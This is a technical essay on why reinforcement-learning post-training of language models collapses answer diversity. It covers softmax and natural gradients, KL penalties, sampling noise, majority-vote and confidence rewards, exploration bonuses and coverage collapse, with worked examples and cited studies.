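Neither update rule exactly describes language-model training, where the optimizer changes weights that all answers share. A language model also samples an answer token by token rather than from one softmax over whole answers, and an early token may settle the approach long before the model makes a mistake. Suppose the first token selects approach A with probability 60% and approach B with probability 40%, and each approach then succeeds half the time. The overall probabilities are again 0.3 for success with A, 0.2 for success with B and 0.5 for failure. But the two approaches now earn the same average reward, so at first the exact gradient does not change the choice between them.

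A's lead still grows, but indirectly. The model samples approach A more often during training, so A's success rate rises faster than B's. Once A is more reliable, the gradient at the first token starts to favor it too. The formula for a single softmax therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty removes the indifference. With coefficient β, the best possible policy is

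π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

All correct answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their ratios. If the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and incorrect answers 0.5, a β of 0.455 changes these to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The natural gradient passes through the same values at 90% accuracy. Varying 1/β produces the same family of policies as varying the natural gradient's training time.

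As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the fully correct policy closest to the reference. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a matching result for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. If training with a KL penalty converges, the correct answers have the same relative shares as in the initial policy, so the penalty can preserve existing variety but not add to it.

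*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to two biases and proves both for the best policy under a KL penalty. One of them, the "reinforcement bias", is that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. In the example, the first answer gains 0.24 and the second gains 0.16, which leaves the split at 60–40 and mode diversity unchanged. So this bias, as proved, does not reduce the variety of correct answers.

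"Selection bias" reduces diversity among correct answers. In the model, a program checks a fixed sample of answers from the original policy, and training treats every answer outside the sample as if it had earned no reward. Common answers are more likely to be in the sample. If two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, a sample of eight has about a 6% chance of missing the first and a 17% chance of missing the second. If the sample includes the first but misses the second, the best policy at β = 0.455 gives the first 79% and the second only 6%, a 93 to 7 split among correct answers. The effect is weaker in GRPO, which draws a new sample every round, so an answer missed once may turn up later.

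Models trained with a KL penalty still lose diversity, even though the best policy under that penalty keeps the ratios. Dymetman's explanation is that the model may be unable to represent the filtered model. It can easily represent a policy that always writes one memorized answer, but it may be unable to represent the right balance among thousands of answers. When β is small, accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference, so training moves toward the accurate policies that the model can represent.

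Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before, so the first token can affect the third only through the second. At β = 0.2, exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

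A bigram model that is always valid can produce at most three different sequences, which explains the drop from nine to three but not the drop from three to one. A policy that picks a first token at random and copies it twice is always valid, and with suitable weights it is closer to the reference than a policy that always writes 000. It therefore scores better at every β, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman also reports collapse at small β in a model that can represent the filtered model exactly, where the steep early gain in accuracy shapes the path of training. So the theorems about KL penalties correctly describe the best policy, but training with a weak penalty may not reach it.

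### What sampling adds

If correct answers start with exactly equal probabilities, exact gradients keep them equal. Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, which rarely divide evenly among the answers. If a group contains six correct rollouts and three correct answers are equally likely, the chance that each answer appears exactly twice is 12%. Otherwise, at least one answer gets more reinforcement than another and becomes slightly more likely, and the exponent of 2 enlarges that difference.

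Lochab and colleagues describe the process as a cycle. The model samples common answers more often, so the update favors them, the gap widens, and rare answers eventually stop appearing in the sampled groups. They tested this in a small simulation that used a single softmax over three correct answers and some wrong ones, which let them observe every probability throughout training. When one correct answer started ahead of the others, it ended with most of the probability. When all three started equal, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them at random.

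Geodesic compared exact and sampled training with two equally good actions and one worse action. With exact gradients, whichever good action started ahead came to dominate. When the two good actions started with equal probability, sampled runs ended at different policies. These policies were further apart with a high learning rate and small groups than with a low learning rate and large groups, because small groups give noisier gradient estimates. Two developers could therefore train the same initial model on the same prompts and get models that prefer different solutions. Geodesic cautions that toy models don't prove the same happens in language models.

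Dang and colleagues make the strongest claim about sampled training. They consider a setting with several equally good answers, one bad answer, and no KL penalty. According to their theorem, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge to a single good answer with probability 1 if the learning rate is small enough.

The published proof contains an error. Let u be the growth in the log-ratio between the leader and another answer during one update. The proof shows that the average of e^u is above 1 and concludes that the average of e^(−u) is below 1. This doesn't follow, because if u is equally likely to be +1 or −1, both averages are about 1.54.

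The error matters for REINFORCE. The version in the paper has no baseline, so it keeps updating even when every answer is correct. Suppose that only two answers remain, both correct, and that the first has probability q. With learning rate η, sampling the first raises the log-ratio by 2η(1 − q), and sampling the second lowers it by 2ηq. The average change is

q × 2η(1 − q) − (1 − q) × 2ηq = 0

The log-ratio therefore has no tendency to rise or fall, but its random steps don't die out, so it never settles. The policy spends longer and longer periods near one answer, but the other always takes the lead again eventually. A developer who stopped training late would almost certainly find one answer dominant, which is lock-in for practical purposes but not convergence to a single answer. A remaining wrong answer adds a small push toward the leader, but this push fades as failures become rare, and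 the proof doesn't show that it is enough to make the lead permanent.

The same conclusion holds for GRPO. GRPO makes no update when a whole group is correct, so the policy doesn't change until a group contains both successes and failures. Such a mixed group always comes eventually, because the failure rate stays constant in the meantime. Each mixed group pushes the leading solution further ahead on average, by an amount that doesn't shrink as accuracy rises, so the lead keeps growing. But each mixed group also cuts the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, so the next one takes longer to appear. Most training runs would end long before the collapse was complete.

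Sampling can also remove solutions through neutral drift alone, as in the urn with constant steps. The equivalent training rule moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way toward the answer in each correct rollout and ignores incorrect rollouts. On average, the policy follows the replicator equation, but drift eventually gives one solution all the probability.

### Dividing the responsibility

The objective permits collapse but doesn't cause it, since exact natural gradients on the same objective preserve the ratios between equally rewarded solutions' probabilities. Ordinary gradients through a softmax systematically shift probability toward the solution that already has the most. Random sampling determines which solution gets ahead when they start out equal, can reverse a small early lead, and causes neutral drift even without this systematic shift.

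This division helps to explain the graph-coloring runs of d'Aliberti and colleagues, where neutral drift with small steps was too slow to account for the convergence. The systematic push depends on how far accuracy rises, even if training visits each problem only a few times. In the two-answer model, a rise from 1% to 90% accuracy turns a 60–40 split into 92–8, and a larger initial lead would leave even less of the second solution. If the model started with low accuracy and already favored one coloring, a single rise to high accuracy could account for most of the convergence. The calculation ignores the weights that different problems share, so it shows that the mechanism is strong enough to cause the convergence but doesn't establish that it did.

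## When the model's own confidence sets the reward

When a program checks the answers, every correct solution gets the same reward, however common it is. Without an answer key, several methods instead give more reward to answers that the model produces more often or more confidently. This strengthens the rich-get-richer feedback and allows a wrong answer to become dominant.

### Training without an answer key

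Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on unlabeled questions, often the same ones it will later be tested on. The model samples a group of answers to each question. Answers that match the group's most frequent answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, this majority-vote reward reinforces 12 even if the correct answer is 15.

Other methods compute the reward from the model's token probabilities instead of a majority vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four of these rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

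| Reward | What scores well | What went wrong in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The group's most frequent answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Token entropy | Next-token distributions with low entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, on average | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A likely answer as a whole | Very short answers |

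The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so each extra token lowers the reward. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but a model can raise the average by repeating predictable words.

A third group of methods keeps the vote but weights each rollout's vote by confidence. Two rollouts weighted 0.9 each then outvote three weighted 0.5 each, by 1.8 to 1.5.

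### Why the leader gains even under the natural gradient

The simplest reward of this kind pays an answer the chance that another rollout agrees with it, which is the answer's own probability. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call it the agreement reward. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two answers changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so

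d/dt log(π1/π2) = π1 − π2

When the model's own confidence sets the reward, the most probable answer increases its lead over the others, whereas equally rewarded answers would keep their relative probabilities. The reward contributes another factor of probability, which raises the feedback exponent from 1 to 2 under the natural gradient and from 2 to 3 under the ordinary gradient.

Majority voting favors the leading answer even more than the agreement reward does. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the agreement reward gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer wins a vote among nine rollouts 73% of the time, and it almost always wins a vote among thousands.

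Suppose a question has one correct answer, with probability p, and one wrong answer. Under the agreement reward and the natural gradient,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The rate is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. It is positive just above 1/2 and negative just below it, so 1/2 is an unstable balance point. A model that starts at 51% ends at 100%, and one that starts at 49% ends at 0%.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Co-RL* for GRPO with majority voting and any odd group size from three up. In a group of three, for example, two correct rollouts push p up, one correct rollout pushes it down by the same amount, and a unanimous group produces no update. A group has two correct rollouts with probability 3p²(1 − p) and one with probability 3p(1 − p)², so upward updates are more common than downward ones exactly when p is above one half.

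Hwang and Hwang prove that under the agreement reward, with little exploration, almost every starting policy converges to the answer that was most common at the start. When there are more than two possible answers, that answer can start with less than half the probability.

Such training therefore helps on a question only if the model's most common answer at the start is correct. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. No wrong answer to the first question appears more than 10% of the time, but one wrong answer to the second appears 45% of the time. Training raises accuracy to 100% on the first question and lowers it to 0% on the second.

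### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority voting and once with rewards based on the true answers. Majority voting did as well or better for a while, but then its reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

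They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. On two it changed its answer from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong.

Rollouts can concentrate on one answer quickly. In a test on four problems with 1,024 rollouts per group, the most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. After 50 steps, it had more than 98% on all four.

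He et al. explain the pattern by a property they call reward–confidence monotonicity. If the model gives one answer more probability than another, that answer also earns more reward, so each update widens the gap in probability. They make an exception for self-certainty, which depends on the shape of the next-token distribution, not on the token the model picks. Suppose the last word of an answer is "yes" with probability 99% and "no" with probability 1%. The log-probability of that word is −0.01 for "yes" and −4.6 for "no", but both answers have the same self-certainty. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, because it rewards text that leads to peaked distributions, but they leave the analysis as an open problem.

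The exception should also cover token entropy. It doesn't depend on which token is chosen either, yet they list it among the rewards that have the property.

Training for 600 steps stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. In one run, the model's initial majority answer was wrong on almost all 32 training problems, but the model still improved on two benchmarks. So a model can become locked into wrong answers on its training questions and get better at others. He et al. suggest that small datasets change the model only locally. Their evidence, which is thin, is that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

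Confident mistakes do the most damage under a majority vote. Suppose 50% of the rollouts give one wrong answer, 30% give the correct answer and 20% give another wrong answer. The vote rewards the 50% and not the 30%, so 80% of the rollouts get the wrong reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a softer reward equal to each answer's share of the rollouts. In this example, the softer reward lowers the average error from 0.80 to 0.50. It is less accurate than the vote when the most common answer is correct. If the 50% answer were correct, the softer reward would be off by 0.38 on average, while the vote would make no errors.

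Tan and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the true rewards in an arithmetic task. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers hurt the final model more than failing to reward right ones. As training went on, the errors made by majority voting and similar rewards shifted toward rewarding wrong answers.

### A race between two close answers

He et al. prove that majority-vote training converges on the initial majority answer, but they assume that the majority never changes. This assumption is reasonable with 1,024 rollouts. With eight rollouts and two nearly equally likely answers, the majority changes from one group to the next, and chance can put the runner-up ahead permanently.

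In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. They start with a single softmax over a fixed list of answers, each with its own score, and track the gap between the two highest scores, which equals log(π1/π2).

Suppose only two answers remain, groups have eight rollouts, and the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. If the step size is η, a 5–3 vote moves the gap between the answers by 0.47η toward the winner. A 4–4 vote, which the method settles at random, moves it by 0.5η, and an 8–0 vote doesn't move it. While the gap is small, each answer is almost equally likely to win a vote. But the leader wins slightly more often, by an amount proportional to the gap, so any gap that opens tends to grow exponentially. Early chance movements grow with it, while late ones hardly matter because the gap is already large.

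The chance movements that count are therefore a sum of many small early ones, which is close to a normal distribution. This gives the lock-in law:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > gap / (σ√η))

Y is a standard normal variable, the gap is its initial value, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. The approximation becomes exact as the step size goes to zero.

In their illustration, a question has ten options with two close leaders, the group size is 8, and the step is 0.02. The runner-up wins in 30% of simulated runs, as the law predicts. In 90% of runs, the last change of leader comes long before the typical run locks in.

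An upset that likely requires a very close start. For two answers and groups of eight, the formula in Hwang and colleagues gives σ ≈ 0.49, from which we can calculate the runner-up's chances:

| Initial shares | Step 0.02 | Step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 28% | 40% |
| 52% and 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 55% and 45% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 60% and 40% | practically 0 | 0.5% |

Larger groups help the leader modestly, since increasing the group size from 8 rollouts to 128 only about halves the gap at which an upset has a given probability.

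If several answers start tied for the lead, each one's chance of winning is the probability that it has the highest score after independent normal noise is added to every initial score. Answers that start well behind the leaders have no chance of winning in the limit of small steps.

### How shared parameters shift the odds

The lock-in law assumes that each answer's score changes independently. In a language model, shared weights tie the scores together, which matters most for the trailing answers. When the leading answers are nearly tied, the vote lowers the score of every trailing answer. If the weights that support a trailing answer also support one of the leaders, that leader's score falls too.

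The balance point is then no longer at equal shares, so one leader can be ahead and still be likely to lose. In one example, the two leaders have 40% of the probability each and the trailing answers share the remaining 20%. The average vote favors neither leader, but the shared weights make the second leader's score rise three times as fast as the first's.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, with the model answering in a single letter. They used 500 questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 questions. They counted a question as locked in once a letter reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 such questions for 300 steps, and the leading letter never lost its lead on any of them.

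Before any training, they measured how strongly an update to each letter moves the others, simulated the training with those effects held fixed, and recorded the predictions. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The predictions scored between 0.12 and 0.16 in the main comparisons. These scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes, although the predictions used no fitted constants.

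The simple law, which assumes no spillover between answers, predicted the outcomes poorly and could match them only with a step size 12 to 40 times the real one. A corrected formula that includes the spillover did nearly as well as the simulation. Hwang and colleagues fixed the formula's code in advance but calculated its predictions only after the training, so comparing them with the outcomes is a weaker test than the simulation.

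A question's outcome can also depend on which other questions are in the training set. In sets of 64 questions trained together with shared parameters, the initial leader won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%. The prediction for questions trained alone was 83%.

The predictions ranked the questions well, but the probabilities were too extreme for the two small models and not extreme enough for the larger one. The experiments also left out clipping, KL penalties and written reasoning. At least for one-letter answers, the results support the account that answers compete early in training and that shared parameters bias the outcome. Nobody has yet made the equivalent forecast for long solutions.

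### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers try to prevent collapse by adding an exploration term, one that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong this term must be. Their simplest case combines the agreement reward with a pull of strength c toward the uniform policy, which gives all n answers the same probability.

When one answer has share M and the others split the rest equally, the reward and the pull balance at

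c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

The largest value of M(1 − M) is 1/4, at M = 1/2. No leader can hold out against a pull stronger than n/(4(n − 1)). At the other end, the uniform policy is stable only if c is above 1/n. With ten answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and 0.278, and they separate three regimes:

- Below 0.10, one answer takes over and ends with more than 90%.
- Between 0.10 and 0.278, the start decides. At c = 0.2, a leader that starts above 24% grows to 76%, and one that starts below 24% sinks back to 10%.
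- Above 0.278, every policy ends up uniform, and the training has erased whatever the model knew about the question.

It is therefore cheaper to prevent a collapse early than to undo one later.

The thresholds depend on the reward. For groups of 16, those of the agreement reward fall slightly, to 0.0875 and 0.243, while those of the majority-vote reward are 0.363 and 0.766. A setting that keeps one method spread out can therefore let the other collapse. Some common remedies don't count as exploration. Raising the sampling temperature, for example, changes how fast this model collapses but not whether it does.

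A more practical form of exploration pays a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G rollouts in a group share an answer, each gets an extra c × log(G/N). Near collapse, a typical group of 16 has 15 rollouts with the leading answer and one with another. The leading answer earns 1 from the vote and a bonus of c × log(16/15), and the other earns only a bonus of c × log 16. The rare answer comes out ahead if

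c × log 15 > 1

so the bonus needs a coefficient above 1/log 15, or 0.37. In general the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

This assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the group above, the standard deviation of the vote reward is √15/16, or 0.24, so the division increases the leading answer's advantage over the other from 1 to 4.1. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be 4.1 times as large to have the same effect. A policy that hasn't collapsed yet has a larger standard deviation, so the division magnifies less and the later bonus has to be only two to three times as large (1.07 instead of 0.37 for ten answers). GRPO also doesn't divide its KL penalty by the standard deviation, so the penalty's effective strength changes with the policy in the same way.

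Hwang and Hwang tested bonuses of 0.8 and about 1.2 times the predicted threshold in runs on multiple-choice questions, with group sizes from 8 to 64. Every run collapsed at the lower bonus, and none did at the higher one.

They then moved to written solutions, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark with groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer before training was wrong on half of them. The predicted threshold was 0.51 before the division, and they used a coefficient of 0.6.

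| | No bonus | Bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps | 66–79% | 0–2% |
| pass@1 | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | 56.1% | 71.0% |

The same bonus added after the division left 62–77% of problems collapsed, about as many as no bonus at all.

The bonus kept correct answers among the samples, but it made ordinary accuracy much lower than training without it did, with pass@1 barely above the untrained model's 35.4%. The retained answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate model chose the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. The bonus therefore reduced the harm from training but didn't make training worthwhile on these problems, which Hwang and Hwang had selected to be hard for majority voting.

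No setting of the bonus could have corrected the questions where the majority answer was wrong. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration treating all answers alike never changes their ranking in a single softmax. It does affect whether the model locks in on one answer to a question, and how firmly.

The same limit applies when the endpoint is fixed in advance. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match its own original distribution raised to a fixed power. Leaving aside the paper's correction for answer length, a power of 2 would turn answer shares of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. Because the target depends on the original model and not on the current one, the feedback stops once the model reaches it, but the answer that was most common at the start is still the most common.

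### Can confidence or coherence overturn a wrong majority?

A method needs information beyond the vote count to correct a wrong majority. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) takes this information from the text of the rollouts. It links rollouts that reach the same answer, and makes a link stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model wrote both with high confidence. It then runs the replicator equation on the rollouts in each group, starting from equal weights, and uses the answer that ends with the most weight as the label.

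Since every rollout starts with the same weight, a bigger group of agreeing rollouts has an initial advantage. A correct minority of size a beats a wrong majority of size b only if its links are more than (b − 1)/(a − 1) times as strong. For 8 against 24, that ratio is 23/7, or about 3.3. Similar wording alone rarely makes that much difference. But the required ratio is lower if the correct rollouts are also more confident. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, it falls to just under 1, and the minority can win.

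Across seven models and six test sets, CoRE improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain majority voting. CoRE was ahead in 27 of the 42 comparisons and behind in 13. It did best on the two harder subsets of MATH-500, where it won 13 of 14 comparisons. That fits the theory, because the correct answer is more often in the minority on hard problems.

The largest margin, 7.5 points, was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. It is less impressive than it looks because CoRE scored 28.7% there, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and confidence-weighted voting without the links scored 36.2%.

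CoRE also depends on the model being more confident in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. When the model is confidently wrong, the weighting favors the wrong answer, and this kind of training tends to make models overconfident. The evidence supports a modest gain on contested questions, but not the claim that CoRE generally corrects wrong majorities.

### Taking the vote from a second model

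Yang and colleagues break the loop at a different point. In Co-RL, two models train side by side, and each earns a reward when its answer matches the other's majority answer, so a model's own mistakes no longer determine its reward.

In the two-answer case, let p_A and p_B be the two models' chances of being correct. A model that trains alone ends up right only if its own chance is above one half. If the two train together at the same learning rate, both end up right when

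p_A + p_B > 1

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time on a question and the second 20%. Alone, the second would lock into the wrong answer. Together, the sum is 1.1, and the first model pulls the second up before the second can pull it down.

Yang and colleagues correctly present this as enlarging the region where both models succeed, but they don't stress that pairing can also make a model fail where it would have succeeded on its own. With chances of 60% and 30%, the first model would have reached the right answer alone, but both end up wrong when paired because the sum, 0.9, is below 1. Pairing helps if the stronger model on each question tends to be further above 50% than the weaker one is below it.

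Yang and colleagues tested Co-RL by pairing Qwen models with Llama models of similar size and giving one of each pair reworded questions. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, the four models averaged between 0.8 and 3.4 points higher with Co-RL than with TTRL. Late in training, TTRL collapsed on the larger pair, and Co-RL finished about 22 points ahead on MATH-500. Because training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, they also trained both models of each pair separately with TTRL and pooled their answers. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

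In a related approach, Tan and colleagues pool the votes of several models, weight them by confidence, and merge the models at the end. They report results 6.2% better than the best method that uses a single model's own reward and 3.6% worse than training with true answers.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Before training, exactly one model in a Qwen–Llama pair was right on 29–31% of problems, compared with 19–25% for two copies of the same model. When both models favor the same wrong answer, each confirms the other's error, and the pair gets locked into that answer just as a single model would.

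## How exploration fails and better answers disappear

When a program checks the answers, a wrong answer no longer earns a reward for being popular. But the model still learns only from answers it writes, so a better answer that it seldom writes can disappear while the average reward keeps rising. This loss of better answers can spread to problems on which the model never got useful feedback.

### Answers too rare to sample

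An answer with probability π appears in a group of K rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. In a group of 16, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 14.9% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance. If training visits the problem eight times and the probabilities don't change, the chances of appearing at least once rise to 72% and 12%. The chance of appearing falls gradually as π decreases, and an answer with a probability below about 4% is missing from most groups of 16.

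If a rare answer is the only correct one, a group of rollouts that misses it produces no update. If the model also has a common correct answer, the group produces an update that doesn't include the rare one. When the policy is a single softmax over answers, GRPO changes an answer's score in proportion to its advantage times the number of rollouts that contain it. An unsampled answer's score therefore doesn't change, but its probability falls if the other scores rise enough.

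Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 50% of the time, a rare correct answer 1% of the time, and 49 different wrong answers 1% of the time each. A group of 16 samples contains the common answer eight times and eight different wrong answers once each, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If each unit of advantage moves an answer's score by 0.01, the common answer rises from 50% to 52.0%, and the rare correct answer, which was not sampled, falls from 1% to 0.96%.

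A rare answer doesn't always lose probability when it goes unsampled. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the update takes a large amount of probability away from it, and every unsampled answer gains some. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, give a sufficient condition for unsampled answers to lose probability: every sampled correct answer is more probable than every sampled wrong one. This tends to hold once the model does well on a problem. An alternative solution may therefore gain a little probability while the model is mostly wrong, then start losing it when another solution becomes the most probable.

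Fan and colleagues attribute this loss to finite sampling. They show that every correct answer gains probability with unlimited samples, but their proof describes the best policy under a KL penalty, not how ordinary gradient updates change the policy. If the rare correct answer replaces one of the wrong rollouts in the example above, it gets direct reinforcement but still falls to 0.97%, because the common answer gets eight times as much. The rare answer also loses probability on average over all possible groups. Larger groups make it appear more often but don't reverse this loss.

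### Committing to a worse answer

So far every correct answer has earned the same reward. Theorists use bandit problems to study whether training eventually finds the better answer when rewards differ. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a policy on a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, using sampled natural gradients and a baseline of −1. The better arm therefore had an advantage of 2 and the worse one an advantage of 1. Both are positive, so whichever arm the algorithm pulls becomes more likely, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share of runs that settled on the zero-reward arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

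An unlucky run of pulls on the worse arm can continue forever. The natural gradient divides each update by the probability of the arm pulled, so every pull of the worse arm lowers the better arm's log-odds by at least the step size. During such a run, the chance of pulling the better arm shrinks geometrically, and its sum over all future steps is finite. If we start from even odds with a step size of 0.5, the chance that the algorithm never pulls the better arm is about 24%.

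With two arms, any fixed baseline between the two rewards fixes the problem, because pulling the worse arm then lowers its probability. But for three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the least noisy gradients can make the policy settle permanently on the 0.7 arm, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with certainty. This is surprising because people usually want a baseline to reduce noise.

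With GRPO's baseline, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage if rewards are 0 or 1. If rewards are graded, say by the share of software tests that a program passes, an answer that scores 0.7 gets a positive advantage whenever its group's average is below 0.7.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures committal behavior with a "committal rate". When an algorithm happens to sample the same option at every step, the total probability of the other options shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^κ after t steps, the algorithm's committal rate on that option is κ. An algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate on every worse option is at most 1.

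The number 1 comes from the same sum that decided when an urn ends in a monopoly: there is a positive chance that the other options never come up again only if κ is above 1. The sampled natural gradient has an infinite rate and the ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1. This reverses part of the earlier comparison: with exact gradients, the natural version preserved the split between equally good answers, but with one sample per step and no baseline it can get stuck on a bad one. (GRPO passes the test trivially, because a group of identical answers produces no update. The test is necessary, though, not sufficient.)

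Fast convergence also trades off against certainty of reaching the best option. Mei and colleagues consider algorithms that commit to the best option no faster than to some worse one, and that never make the best option less likely after sampling it. Such an algorithm can converge to the best option with certainty or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. They suggest running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best run. If each run independently has a 22% chance of failing, three runs will all fail about 1% of the time.

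### Certain in the limit, stuck in practice

The ordinary gradient looks safe by this standard. *Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, proves that the sampled softmax gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. The update to a sampled arm is multiplied by 1 − π, where π is the arm's probability, so updates shrink as π approaches 1 and the algorithm never samples one arm forever.

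The paper's simulation shows that a finite run can still end without converging to the best arm. It had four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged. At 100, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse arm at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

We can calculate how long an escape takes when the gradients are exact. Suppose two answers remain, the better one pays Δ more, and its probability has fallen to a small value q. Under the ordinary gradient, the training needed to bring it back to 50%, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, is roughly

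1/(2Δq)

With Δ = 0.1, the ordinary gradient needs about 5,000 units of training to recover a better answer with probability 0.1%, and about 5 million if the probability is one in a million. The exact natural gradient would need 69 and 138 units. The better answer is certain to recover in every case, but a run that visits each problem eight times, as the graph-coloring runs did, ends long before the ordinary gradient can recover it. The outcome of such a run therefore depends on how rare the better answer becomes during training.

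### Coverage collapse

It can become extremely rare, even without sampling noise. In November 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed an example with a single prompt and exact gradients:

- The best answer pays 1 and starts with a probability of 1/6.
- The runner-up pays 1 − 3ε and starts with 1/3.
- About 1/ε worthless answers pay 0 and share the remaining half.

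Training succeeds if the average reward stays within ε of 1. A policy that always gives the second-best answer falls 2ε short of the 1 − ε threshold, so a successful policy must give the best answer with probability at least 2/3.

We calculated the next table from the formula for the ordinary gradient, using ε = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.2 and no KL penalty.

| Steps (approximate) | Average reward | Best answer | Runner-up | Worthless answers |
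|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 17 | 0.60 | 16.7% | 44.9% | 38.4% |
| 41 | 0.73 | 13.8% | 61.5% | 24.7% |
| 84 | 0.86 | 8.0% | 80.2% | 11.8% |
| 190 | 0.93 | 3.1% | 92.8% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.969 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The reward rises because both good answers gain probability from the worthless ones. As with equal rewards, an answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. At the start, the best answer's advantage is only slightly larger than the runner-up's (0.51 versus 0.48), but the runner-up is twice as probable. The runner-up's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.16, while the best answer's rises at only 0.085.

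The best answer begins to gain on the runner-up only when the combined probability of the worthless answers falls below about 6% of the best answer's probability. In the last row, their combined probability is still slightly higher than the best answer's. By then, only 1.5% of groups of 16 would contain the best answer, so a real run with sampled gradients would almost never sample it.

Huang and colleagues prove that this happens for any ε up to 1/64, any learning rate up to 0.2, and any strength of KL penalty toward the base model. For training to succeed, the best answer's probability must first fall below

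7 × e^(−1/(4√ε))

and the reward rises at every step of that fall. The bound is modest at ε = 0.001, where it gives about one in 390. At ε = 0.0001 it gives less than one in ten billion. The number of steps needed for success grows in the same exponential way. Without a KL penalty the bound on steps is far higher still, at least 4 × 10^25 for ε = 0.001.

The paper's coverage number is an inverse probability. It is the average number of samples needed to see a best answer, so a larger number is worse. The base model in the example has a coverage number of 6, and the last row of the table corresponds to about 1,000.

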